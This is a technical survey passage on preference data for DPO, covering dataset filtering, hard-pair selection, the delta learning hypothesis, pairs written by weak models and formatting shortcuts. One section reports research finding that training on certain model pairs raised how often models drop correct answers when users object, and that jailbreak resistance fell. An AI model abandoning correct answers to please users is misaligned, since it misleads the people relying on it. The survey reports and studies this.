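A smaller set can also give better results than a larger one because its pairs are better. *When Data is the Algorithm* compares five open datasets under the same training settings and builds a new one, UltraMix, from parts of them. The five are Tülu 3's mix for its 8-billion-parameter model, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, a coding set called Code-Preference-Pairs, and a general mix of about 40,000 pairs named after the ORPO algorithm.

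The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to label each prompt's subject, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model to score both answers. In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. Agreement was higher for the coding set, where a missing feature or a syntax error often makes the worse answer easy to spot. Many of the disagreements may be near-ties or mistakes by the reward model, so they don't show that 20 to 30 per cent of the labels are wrong.

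To build UltraMix, the researchers kept pairs whose prompt was well written and not very easy, and whose label matched the reward model's ranking. They dropped pairs whose chosen answer had a low score and kept one pair per prompt, which left 170,000 pairs. Models trained on these pairs did worse at coding and on IFEval than models trained on the Tülu 3 mix. The researchers found that their filters had removed too many requests for information and reasoning problems. They put back 17,000 maths and coding pairs, then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with slightly less well-written prompts. The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30 per cent fewer than the Tülu 3 mix.

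The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks for two models that had been through Tülu 3's SFT stage.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO mix | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 mix | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Tülu 3 mix, keeping only pairs where the reward model agrees | 54.9 | 60.5 |
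| Mixture filtered only by the reward model | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Mixture filtered only by prompt quality | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix scored higher than the Tülu 3 mix by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. The researchers chose the last additions to UltraMix after seeing scores on these benchmarks, which tilts the comparison in its favour. But UltraMix also scored 1.1 to 1.9 points higher on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

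Drawing on more sources doesn't explain the gain. The Tülu 3 mix alone, filtered to remove pairs that the reward model ranked the other way, beat the 170,000-pair UltraMix on Llama and matched it on Qwen. A mixture with only that filter did worse than the unfiltered Tülu 3 mix, with Llama scoring 13.8 on MATH, compared with 22.7. The larger gain came after the researchers restored the subjects that their filters had cut too heavily.

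The UltraMix experiments did not include a training run on 190,000 randomly chosen pairs from the Tülu 3 mix, so some of the gain could come from shorter training. However, scores rose as UltraMix grew from 170,000 to 190,000 pairs, which is evidence against this explanation.

### Removing doubtful pairs

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Some methods ask GPT-4o which answer is better. Others use reward models, including a committee of six public ones that vote on each label. The rest use simple measures of the prompt or of how well the prompt predicts the answer. For several methods, Yeh and Li tried both removing the suspect pairs and swapping their labels.

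They trained Llama 3 8B on each original dataset and each cleaned version. The table shows the average score each model's answers received from a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. Scores are comparable only within a column. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, and HelpSteer2 is a successor to HelpSteer.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
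| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs GPT-4o disagrees with | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs most of the committee disagrees with | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Swap the labels on those pairs instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep 6,000 prompts chosen for diversity | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest score on every dataset. Swapping the labels on the same pairs scored lower each time, and on the safety data it roughly halved the original score. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee had rejected from HelpSteer2. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither answer to such a prompt is much good, so swapping the labels can't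 fix the pair. Swapping also reverses some labels that were correct.

GPT-4o did less well as a lone judge, apparently because it had to pick a winner even when both answers were harmful. About half of those pairs stayed in because its choice matched the label by chance. Six reward models tended to split their votes on such pairs, which made removal more likely.

How much cleaning helps depends on the data. Yeh and Li repeated the majority-vote test on four other base models. Cleaning raised the score for all four on HH-RLHF and the safety data, but lowered it in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They also repeated the SFT stage on the chosen answers from each cleaned dataset, so part of any gain may come from better SFT examples instead of better preference pairs.

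Yeh and Li recommend removing 20 to 30 per cent of a dataset, but their reward scores give only mixed support for that range. They tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent with two methods on all four datasets. Removing 10 per cent gave the highest score in four of these eight combinations, and removing 40 per cent did in one. With one method, removing any of these shares from UltraFeedback gave a lower score than no cleaning. Their other measure is how often GPT-4o rates the new model's answer as at least as good as the old model's. It is hard to interpret because ties count as successes, so two identical models would score above 50 per cent.

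Scores taken right after DPO can also understate a filter's benefit. In about a fifth of Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues limited this difference in their chat data, which made the model's answers shorter and lowered its scores on AIME and MATH. But after verifiable-reward training, the model that started from the filtered data was better. They suspect shorter answers helped because the 7-billion-parameter model was limited to 8,000 tokens per answer during that stage.

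### Hard pairs

Developers usually clean data to remove errors. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that they should also remove correct pairs that are too difficult for the model. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each with DPO.
2. Measure each model's DPO loss on the half it hasn't seen. A high loss means that the model ranks the pair wrongly or can barely tell the answers apart.
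3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest losses, in order from easy to hard.

Gao and colleagues found that models from different families learned to rank the same pairs early and had difficulty with the same hard pairs. Selective DPO, which used the easiest half of UltraFeedback, raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9 to 16 per cent over ordinary DPO. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard made little difference, so the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs.

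Wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason performance drops on the hardest pairs. Gao and colleagues swapped the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs in a small, carefully curated dataset, and performance still dropped when the model reached them. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the drop either. Larger models could use more of this data. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters performed best when trained on 64 per cent of it, and one with 14 billion performed best with 81 per cent.

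These results come from chat tests scored by a judge or a reward model. In many of the easy pairs, the longer or better-formatted answer may have won, and a judge would give a model higher scores for learning to write such answers. The method also takes about 3.5 times as much compute as ordinary DPO, because it needs six runs on half the data and then a final run on half the data.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite. It uses a policy already trained with DPO to calculate the implicit reward gap for each pair, then keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps, on the reasoning that a policy has the most left to learn from them. DPO also weights such pairs more heavily than those with a wide margin.

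Both sides can be right about different pairs. A hard pair may show a subtle difference that the model can learn or one that it can only memorise, and neither the loss nor the reward gap shows which. Before adopting either rule, a developer should compare the subset it selects with a random subset of the same size.

### Tests that hold the count fixed

To test whether prompt variety matters more than the number of pairs, researchers have to vary the prompts while keeping the number of pairs fixed. Some of the experiments come close to this.

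| Test | Held fixed | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, subject mix | Total data budget | Share of each subject | Hand-made mixes beat near-uniform sampling |
| Olmo 3, one subject enlarged | 100,000 pairs | Half the general pairs replaced with pairs on one subject | More code prompts lowered coding scores |
| Tülu 3, prompt reuse | 100,000 prompts | Whether the model had seen them in SFT | New prompts slightly better |
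| Yeh and Li | 6,000 prompts | Selection for diversity or complexity | No consistent winner |

The Olmo 3 test that enlarged one subject comes closest to testing variety directly, because it narrows the range of prompts while keeping the number of pairs the same. When that subject was coding, the model trained on the narrower set did worse even at coding. Ettinger and colleagues point out that a prompt's subject doesn't determine how much the two answers differ. Adding coding prompts is of little use if both answers to each one contain similar code.

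The hand-made mixes show that the choice of subjects matters, but they don't show that the widest range is best. The team used the earlier tests to design nine mixes and picked the one that scored best, which gives it an advantage over a single baseline even if the mixes are equally good.

In Yeh and Li's test, a program tagged each prompt with its topics and tasks. The complexity rule kept the prompts with the most tags, and the diversity rule skipped prompts whose tags were already in the selection. The diversity rule gave higher reward scores on three of the four datasets, but with GPT-4o as the judge, the complexity rule did better on two and tied on a third. The test did not include a random set of 6,000 for comparison. Still, either selection beat the full HH-RLHF dataset, which has more than 20 times as many pairs, so most of its pairs were adding little or doing harm.

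Other studies fix the prompts and change only the answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) builds 21 datasets from the same 100,000 Tülu 3 prompts to study answer quality, and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) varies which models write the answers. Ivison and colleagues tested 14 datasets on Tülu 2 and found that size is also a poor guide across datasets. But those datasets differed in answers and labels as well, so they can't isolate the effect of varied prompts.

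### When several pairs per prompt can help

The re-pairing that failed in Tülu 3 used old answers and derived its labels from old ratings. More pairs per prompt can add information if the answers or the judgments are new.

New judgments reduce error. Suppose a rater compares A with B once, and the estimated gap has an error variance of 1. Comparing A with C and C with B gives a second, noisier estimate of the same gap, with a variance of 2, and going through D gives a third. If all the errors are independent, combining the estimates gives

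$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}} = 0.5,$$

which is half the variance of the direct comparison. UltraFeedback's extra pairs don't have this benefit, because all six come from the same four sets of ratings. If GPT-4 overrated answer C, every pair that includes C has the same error.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on several pairs per prompt. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving up to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer was used in many separate updates. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in the same batch prevented the overfitting and made the reward model more accurate on new data. DPO may behave differently.

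The evidence for new answers is better. In the summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues, the policy's own newly scored summaries helped far more than extra prompts. Summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task, though, and may take fewer prompts to cover than the full range of requests users make to a chat model.

A team that wants 60,000 preference pairs could collect two answers to each of 60,000 prompts, or four answers to each of 10,000 prompts and use all six pairs from each prompt. The first plan needs 120,000 answers and the second 40,000. None of the experiments above compares two such sets at equal size. For a general chat model, the Tülu 3 results favour spending a fixed budget on new prompts, but fresh answers from the model being trained are a better use of it for a narrow task with few prompts.

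## How good the chosen answer must be

Every new prompt needs two new answers. In the Tülu 3 pipeline, models, most of them large, write the answers and GPT-4o rates them. This assumes that a model learns most from answers better than its own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* challenges this, proposing that DPO can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes, provided the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. If so, a team could make useful pairs with small, cheap models and no judge.

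### Three headings over two

For such pairs, the hypothesis predicts that SFT on the chosen answers won't help the model and may harm it, but DPO on the pairs will make the model's answers better than the chosen ones.

The researchers first tested this with a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They treated more headings as better and trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

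| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the model's heading count towards three. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the count to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, and reversing the labels cut the count to 1.1. The direction of the difference in headings must therefore have caused the change, and nothing in the pairs showed the model where to stop.

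The effect was much smaller when the paired answers differed in ordinary quality. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers raised its average on eight tests from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on those answers instead lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could be due to chance, although the results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts.

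The contrast with SFT was clearer in a pilot that used only UltraFeedback answers from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. DPO on pairs of these answers raised that model's average from 57.8 to 59.0, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 54.0.

### Small models in place of GPT-4o

For a full-scale test, the researchers kept Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and its preference prompts, about 265,000 after they removed duplicates. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote all the rejected ones. No judge checked which answer was better. The averages below cover 11 tests and leave out safety.

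| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs worked as well as training on the original data, for which GPT-4o's ratings alone cost about $10,000. Generating the new answers took about 6 per cent of the original computation. GPT-4o, the judge in the original pipeline, gave the original chosen answers an average of 4.44 out of 5 and the Qwen 3B answers 3.98. The same method raised OLMo 2 7B's score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its original preference data. It also worked with SimPO, which brought the Tülu model's score to 62.4.

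The averages make Qwen 3B look no better than the model in training, but the two have different strengths.

| Test | Tülu 3 SFT model | Qwen 2.5 3B | Tülu model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |

The gain on MATH could be ordinary learning from a stronger model, since Qwen 3B solves twice as many of the problems as the model it helped to train. IFEval is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the score rose by 7 points even though Qwen 3B did worse on it than the model it helped to train. The Llama pairs similarly raised GSM8K from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3.2 3B itself scores 75.7.

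Model size was a fairly reliable label. It matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5 per cent of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. In some of the pairs the researchers read, only the larger model was right, and in others it gave more detail or showed its working. The chosen answers were slightly shorter on average, at 709 tokens against 777, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the gains.

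### How wide the gap has to be

The researchers then made 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale, and each dataset's quality gap was the difference between its two models' average ratings. Scores after DPO rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's original data followed the same trend.

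Three datasets did much worse than expected from the gap between the paired models. Pairing the 1.5B model with the 0.5B one helped less than expected, probably because the chosen answers were much worse than the Tülu model's own. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one left the Tülu model worse than before. In both of these 72B runs, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. The researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own. This would be a harmful case of likelihood displacement.

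The best DPO result for each model that wrote chosen answers improved little once that model was about as good as the one being trained. This comparison favours the 72B model, which had six chances to produce a best result while the 3B model had only two, so the flat trend is more convincing. By contrast, SFT helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and its results kept improving as that model got stronger. Even so, SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with the 3B model's.

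### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also includes a proof for a much simpler model, a logistic-regression classifier that sorts points into two classes. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. An angle of 36 degrees gives 80 per cent accuracy, 54 degrees gives 70 per cent and 72 degrees gives 60 per cent.

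Suppose the student is 80 per cent accurate and its two teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate. Training makes the student prefer the stronger teacher's labels to the weaker one's. On average, this moves the student in the direction of the stronger teacher minus the weaker one. The table splits each direction, scaled to length 1, into a correct part and separate errors. It assumes the three classifiers make unrelated errors.

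| | Correct part | Student's error | Stronger teacher's error | Weaker teacher's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger teacher | 0.59 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Weaker teacher | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Stronger minus weaker | 0.28 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.95 |

The difference has a positive correct part because the stronger teacher is closer to the truth, even though both teachers are worse than the student. Adding a tenth of the difference to the student raises its accuracy to 80.2 per cent. Adding a fifth lowers it to 79.8 per cent because the teachers' errors build up, so the student improves only if training stops in time.

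The proof gives a condition for the first steps to help:

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e > 0.$$

Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the correct parts of the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The term $e$ measures how closely the errors in the teachers' difference line up with the student's error, and it is zero in the table. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated errors are nearly always close to perpendicular, so $e$ is usually small. With these three accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of randomly drawn teacher pairs can improve the student.

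The factor $1 - \alpha_0^2$ falls from 0.35 for a student with 80 per cent accuracy to 0.02 for one with 95 per cent, so a strong student has much less to gain from the same teachers.

Real language models aren't random draws. If two teachers from the same family share an error, the subtraction helpfully cancels it. But if the stronger teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker one does, training reinforces those errors. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's and doesn't explain why gains level off at a gap of 0.55.

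### Olmo 3 Think's preference data

Ai2 used this approach for Olmo 3 Think because the usual pipeline, in which a judge chooses among answers from a varied pool of models, was impractical when few open models wrote out their reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 32B write the chosen answer to each of 200,000 prompts and Qwen3 0.6B write the rejected one, both with their reasoning. They filtered the chosen answers for unsuitable topics and for claims to be another developer's model, but left the rejected answers unfiltered because a bad rejected answer may make the contrast more useful.

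DPO on these pairs improved the model even though SFT on the chosen answers made it worse, which supports the claim that a model can learn something from a pair that it can't learn from the chosen answer alone. But Qwen3 32B was much stronger than the model being trained, so this isn't a test of learning from weaker models.

A wide gap in ability didn't guarantee improvement on every test either. On IFEval, Qwen3 32B scored 25 points higher than Qwen3 0.6B, yet DPO on their answers lowered the Olmo model's score from 79.7 to 75.2.

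### Useful and noisy differences

Two models differ in more than quality, and DPO trains on all the differences between their answers. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a measure of how much of the difference in a pair is useful, the distance calibrated reward margin:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r) - 0.5}{d + p + 1}.$$

The numerator depends on $r$, the chosen answer's reward-model score minus the rejected answer's. In the denominator, $d$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. For the same $r$, a denominator ten times as large makes DCRM a tenth as high. A pair whose answers differ only in one corrected date therefore has a higher DCRM than a pair whose answers also differ in tone, layout and length.

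Huang and Goyal used answers from Gemma 2 9B and the weaker Mistral 7B to train two small Llama models. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| How the pairs were made | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Gemma's answer always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| Same answers, labelled by a reward model | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Highest DCRM among several answers from each model | 16.8 | 24.5 |
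| Model's own answers, labelled by a reward model | 22.4 | 22.8 |

Always preferring the answer from Gemma, the stronger model, did little for Llama 2 and made Llama 3.2 worse. The reward model scored Mistral's answer higher in roughly 30 per cent of the pairs, which means that many of the labels favouring Gemma may have been wrong. Gemma also used more emoji, and the trained models picked up such habits. Selecting pairs by DCRM helped, although this version had more answers to choose from than the two above it.

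Across datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 0.43 for the reward model's score difference alone. This correlation is moderate, and any bias in the reward model also affects DCRM.

These results don't refute the model-size rule, because Gemma and Mistral come from different families and so differ more in style. But pairs from models in the same family can also fail. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training on pairs from 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter ZeroSearch models lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect that the two models had learned different things because their training tasks differed in difficulty. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* argues that using any fixed pair of models teaches shortcut features.

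A larger model can also be more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. Qwen3 32B did this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data includes pairs from these two models, and its rate rose from 12 per cent after SFT to 32 per cent after DPO. Training on only the Qwen pairs gave a rate of 35 per cent, and training with the labels reversed gave 0.6 per cent.

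The pairs contained no clear examples of a model backing down in this way, so filtering out bad examples wouldn't have solved the problem. Across 15 pairings of teacher models, the log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of backing down explained 76 per cent of the variation in the trained model's rate. A developer could therefore test both teachers for unwanted behaviour before making any pairs.

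Safety scores are harder to predict from the models that generated the pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B model, and training on pairs from these two models cut the Tülu model's average score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. Llama 3.2 3B is harder to trick than the 1B model, but training on their pairs still cut the score to 82.0. Tülu 3's original data cut it to 79.1, so the prompts may have caused much of the drop.

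### The case for better chosen answers

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* starts from the same Tülu 3 SFT model and concludes that the chosen answer's quality matters far more than the gap between it and the rejected answer. The researchers collected five answers to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They then changed one property of the pairs at a time, as far as the available answers allowed. The gaps in the table are differences in reward-model scores, which aren't comparable with GPT-4o's five-point ratings.

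| What changed | What stayed the same | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, from fourth-best to best | Worst answer rejected | 25.8 → 36.5 |
| Rejected answer, from second-best to worst | Best answer chosen | 33.6 → 36.5 |
| Better chosen answers | Average gap of about 3.5 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better chosen answers | Average gap of about 1.4 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Gap, from 1.9 to 3.5 | Chosen answers | 31.6 → 33.0 |
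| Gap, from 1.3 to 4.5 | Chosen answers | 28.4 → 29.2 |

Improving the chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added 0.8 to 2.9 points. On MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K, improving the chosen answers added only 0.7 to 3.1 points.

The paper also derives the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$:

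$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

If β is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected answers, this policy reproduces the distribution of chosen answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the chosen answers limit how good the policy can become. With other rejected answers, though, the same formula allows the policy to do better than the chosen answers. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer half the time, while 30 per cent of the chosen answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones are good. With β = 1, the formula's policy writes good answers 63 per cent of the time, although both sets of answers are worse than the reference model's. The heading experiment is a practical example, since no chosen answer in the winning run had more than three headings.

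In another of the paper's experiments, SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8. DPO with the same chosen answers, and rejected answers sampled from the policy during training, gave a score of 37.6. The model could therefore still learn a great deal by imitating the chosen answers, which helps to explain the paper's results. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* instead concerns chosen answers that no longer improve the model when used for SFT.

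### Weak pairs for reasoning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested both ideas on Nemotron-8B, which already reasons at length. Their strong data paired correct and incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 16,500 maths problems. Their weak data paired answers from s1-7B with answers from s1-3B, two much weaker reasoning models, without checking the answers. DPO improved the model by similar amounts on both datasets. SFT improved it when trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers but made it worse when trained on s1-7B's.

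Lee and colleagues next kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and used progressively stronger models for the chosen ones. Maths scores barely changed, but scores on science and code, which weren't in the training data, rose steadily. They credit the wider gap between chosen and rejected answers. But because the rejected answers stayed the same, the gap widened only as the chosen answers improved, so the better chosen answers could explain the gains equally well.

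Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the delta learning hypothesis. Lee and colleagues took answers from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and made pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1 per cent on maths before training on these pairs and between 71.9 and 73.0 afterwards. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse preference raised the score.

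Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But they didn't select these pairs for better reasoning in the chosen answer, so it is unclear why a wrong answer would teach the model to reason better. Any DPO training on maths problems may produce some of the gain. A run with randomly assigned labels would help to settle this.

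Training on 5,000 pairs selected by reasoning quality gave hard-maths scores within 0.65 points of those from training on all 16,500. An LLM judge rated answers from s1-32B and s1-3B on five aspects, including whether they used the facts in the problem and whether each step followed from the last. The selected pairs were those with the widest gap in any one aspect, and the gap in how well the steps followed was the most reliable guide. There was no comparison with 5,000 random pairs, so a smaller dataset might have been enough without the ratings.

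### Where the findings conflict

The studies largely agree about the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, widening the gap stopped helping beyond a certain point, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may have tested only gaps that were already wide enough. Xiao and colleagues found that the rejected answer had much larger effects when it was almost as good as the chosen one. Under both accounts, DPO should have little to learn from such pairs.

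They also agree that very poor chosen answers limit the gain. The Qwen 1.5B answers helped less than better answers did, and some of the low-ranked UltraFeedback answers may have been equally far below the Tülu model's own level.

The results conflict mainly over chosen answers that are already better than the model's own. In the Qwen experiments, generating the chosen answers with a 72B model instead of a 3B one brought little further benefit, while in the UltraFeedback experiments better answers kept raising the score. The choice of tests explains part of this difference, because the largest UltraFeedback gains were on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of the 11 tests in the Qwen averages. The way the answers were chosen may explain more. Picking the best of five answers with a reward model selects for the qualities it scores highly, and an LLM judge may score the same qualities highly. Using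 a larger generator doesn't select for those qualities so directly.

A developer can find out which situation applies by running SFT on a small sample of the proposed chosen answers. If that improves the model, higher-quality chosen answers are probably worth paying for. If it makes the model worse, the answers may still be useful when paired with clearly weaker ones, and a short DPO run would show whether they are.

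## How many models should write the answers

If a dataset has only two generators and the larger one's answer always counts as better, one model writes every chosen answer and the other writes every rejected one. Any habit that distinguishes the two models then also predicts the label. If the larger model tends to use headings and the smaller one doesn't, headings become a shortcut feature, because DPO can lower its loss by making the policy add them whether or not they help the reader. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, from October 2026, includes a formula for how much such a habit reveals about the label and tests whether training on pairs from two models produces a worse policy than training on pairs from many.

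### Guessing the label from one habit

Suppose someone has to guess which answer in a pair was chosen, and can only check for headings. If one answer has headings and the other doesn't, they pick the one with headings. If both have them or neither does, they toss a coin. With a fixed pair of generators, the guess is right with probability

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert,$$

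where $p_c$ is how often the model that writes the chosen answers uses headings, and $p_r$ is how often the other model does. If the rejected answers have more headings, the guesser picks the answer without them.

If the chosen answer always comes from a larger model that uses headings in 80 per cent of its answers, and the rejected one from a smaller model that independently uses them in 30 per cent, then only the chosen answer has headings in 56 per cent of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), and only the rejected answer has them in 6 per cent (0.2 × 0.3). In the other 38 per cent, both answers or neither have headings, so a random guess is right half the time. Guessing that the answer with headings is the chosen one, and guessing at random when headings don't distinguish them, is therefore right 75 per cent of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the two models' heading rates differ by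 the same amount however large the dataset is.

In a pool, the model that uses more headings writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so the gaps in headings partly cancel. If the gap is +0.5 in half the pairs and −0.3 in the other half, the average gap is 0.1 and the guess is right only 55 per cent of the time.

An average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut, though. If the larger model uses headings 60 points more often than the smaller one in maths and 60 points less often in chat, headings don't predict the label across an even mix. But a policy can easily distinguish maths problems from chat requests, and within each subject headings predict the label 80 per cent of the time. A pool therefore helps only if its models swap roles within each subject.

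Using a pool of models also cannot remove a habit that correlates with quality or that the judge scores highly, such as writing long answers. Ettinger and colleagues found that the preference for longer answers was about as strong in Olmo 3's judged pairs, which came from a pool, as in its pairs from two Qwen3 models.

The formula measures how available a shortcut is, but the model may not learn to use it during training. Real quality also predicts the label, so it takes experiments to find out whether shortcuts do harm.

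### Five pairs of models against a judged pool

The researchers started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the answers and an LLM judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but had five pairs of models write new answers, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. They then trained the 1-billion-parameter SFT model on each version of the data with length-normalised DPO. Before this training, the model averaged 38.75 across IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and 500 MATH problems.

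| Source of the pairs | Chosen answer longer (%) | Median difference in length (characters) | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judged pool | 55 | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81 | 524 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82 | 510 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44 | −8 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87 | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48 | 0 | −0.88 |

The judged data added 4.80 points, while the five single pairs lost 0.14 points on average. Length bias can't be the main reason for the difference, because the two OLMo 2 pairs had almost none and still did worse than the Qwen3 pairs, which had a lot.

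The researchers also trained six finished chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and scored them on seven tests. The judged data beat the pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B on all six models, by 1.0 to 4.1 points, and the Qwen3 pairs left three of the six worse than before. The judged data did not always beat pairs from other generators. Mistral 7B gained 0.52 points from the judged data and 0.80 from the Gemma 2 pairs.

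To look for shortcuts other than length, the researchers took answers to GSM8K problems and recorded 11 formatting features, such as boxed final answers, rows of hash signs, bold text and numbered lists. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using only these features. Its score was how often it ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, where guessing gives 50 per cent. It scored 83 per cent for one pair of generators and 100 per cent for another, which means that formatting alone fully separated the second pair's chosen and rejected answers, without any information about whether the sums were right.

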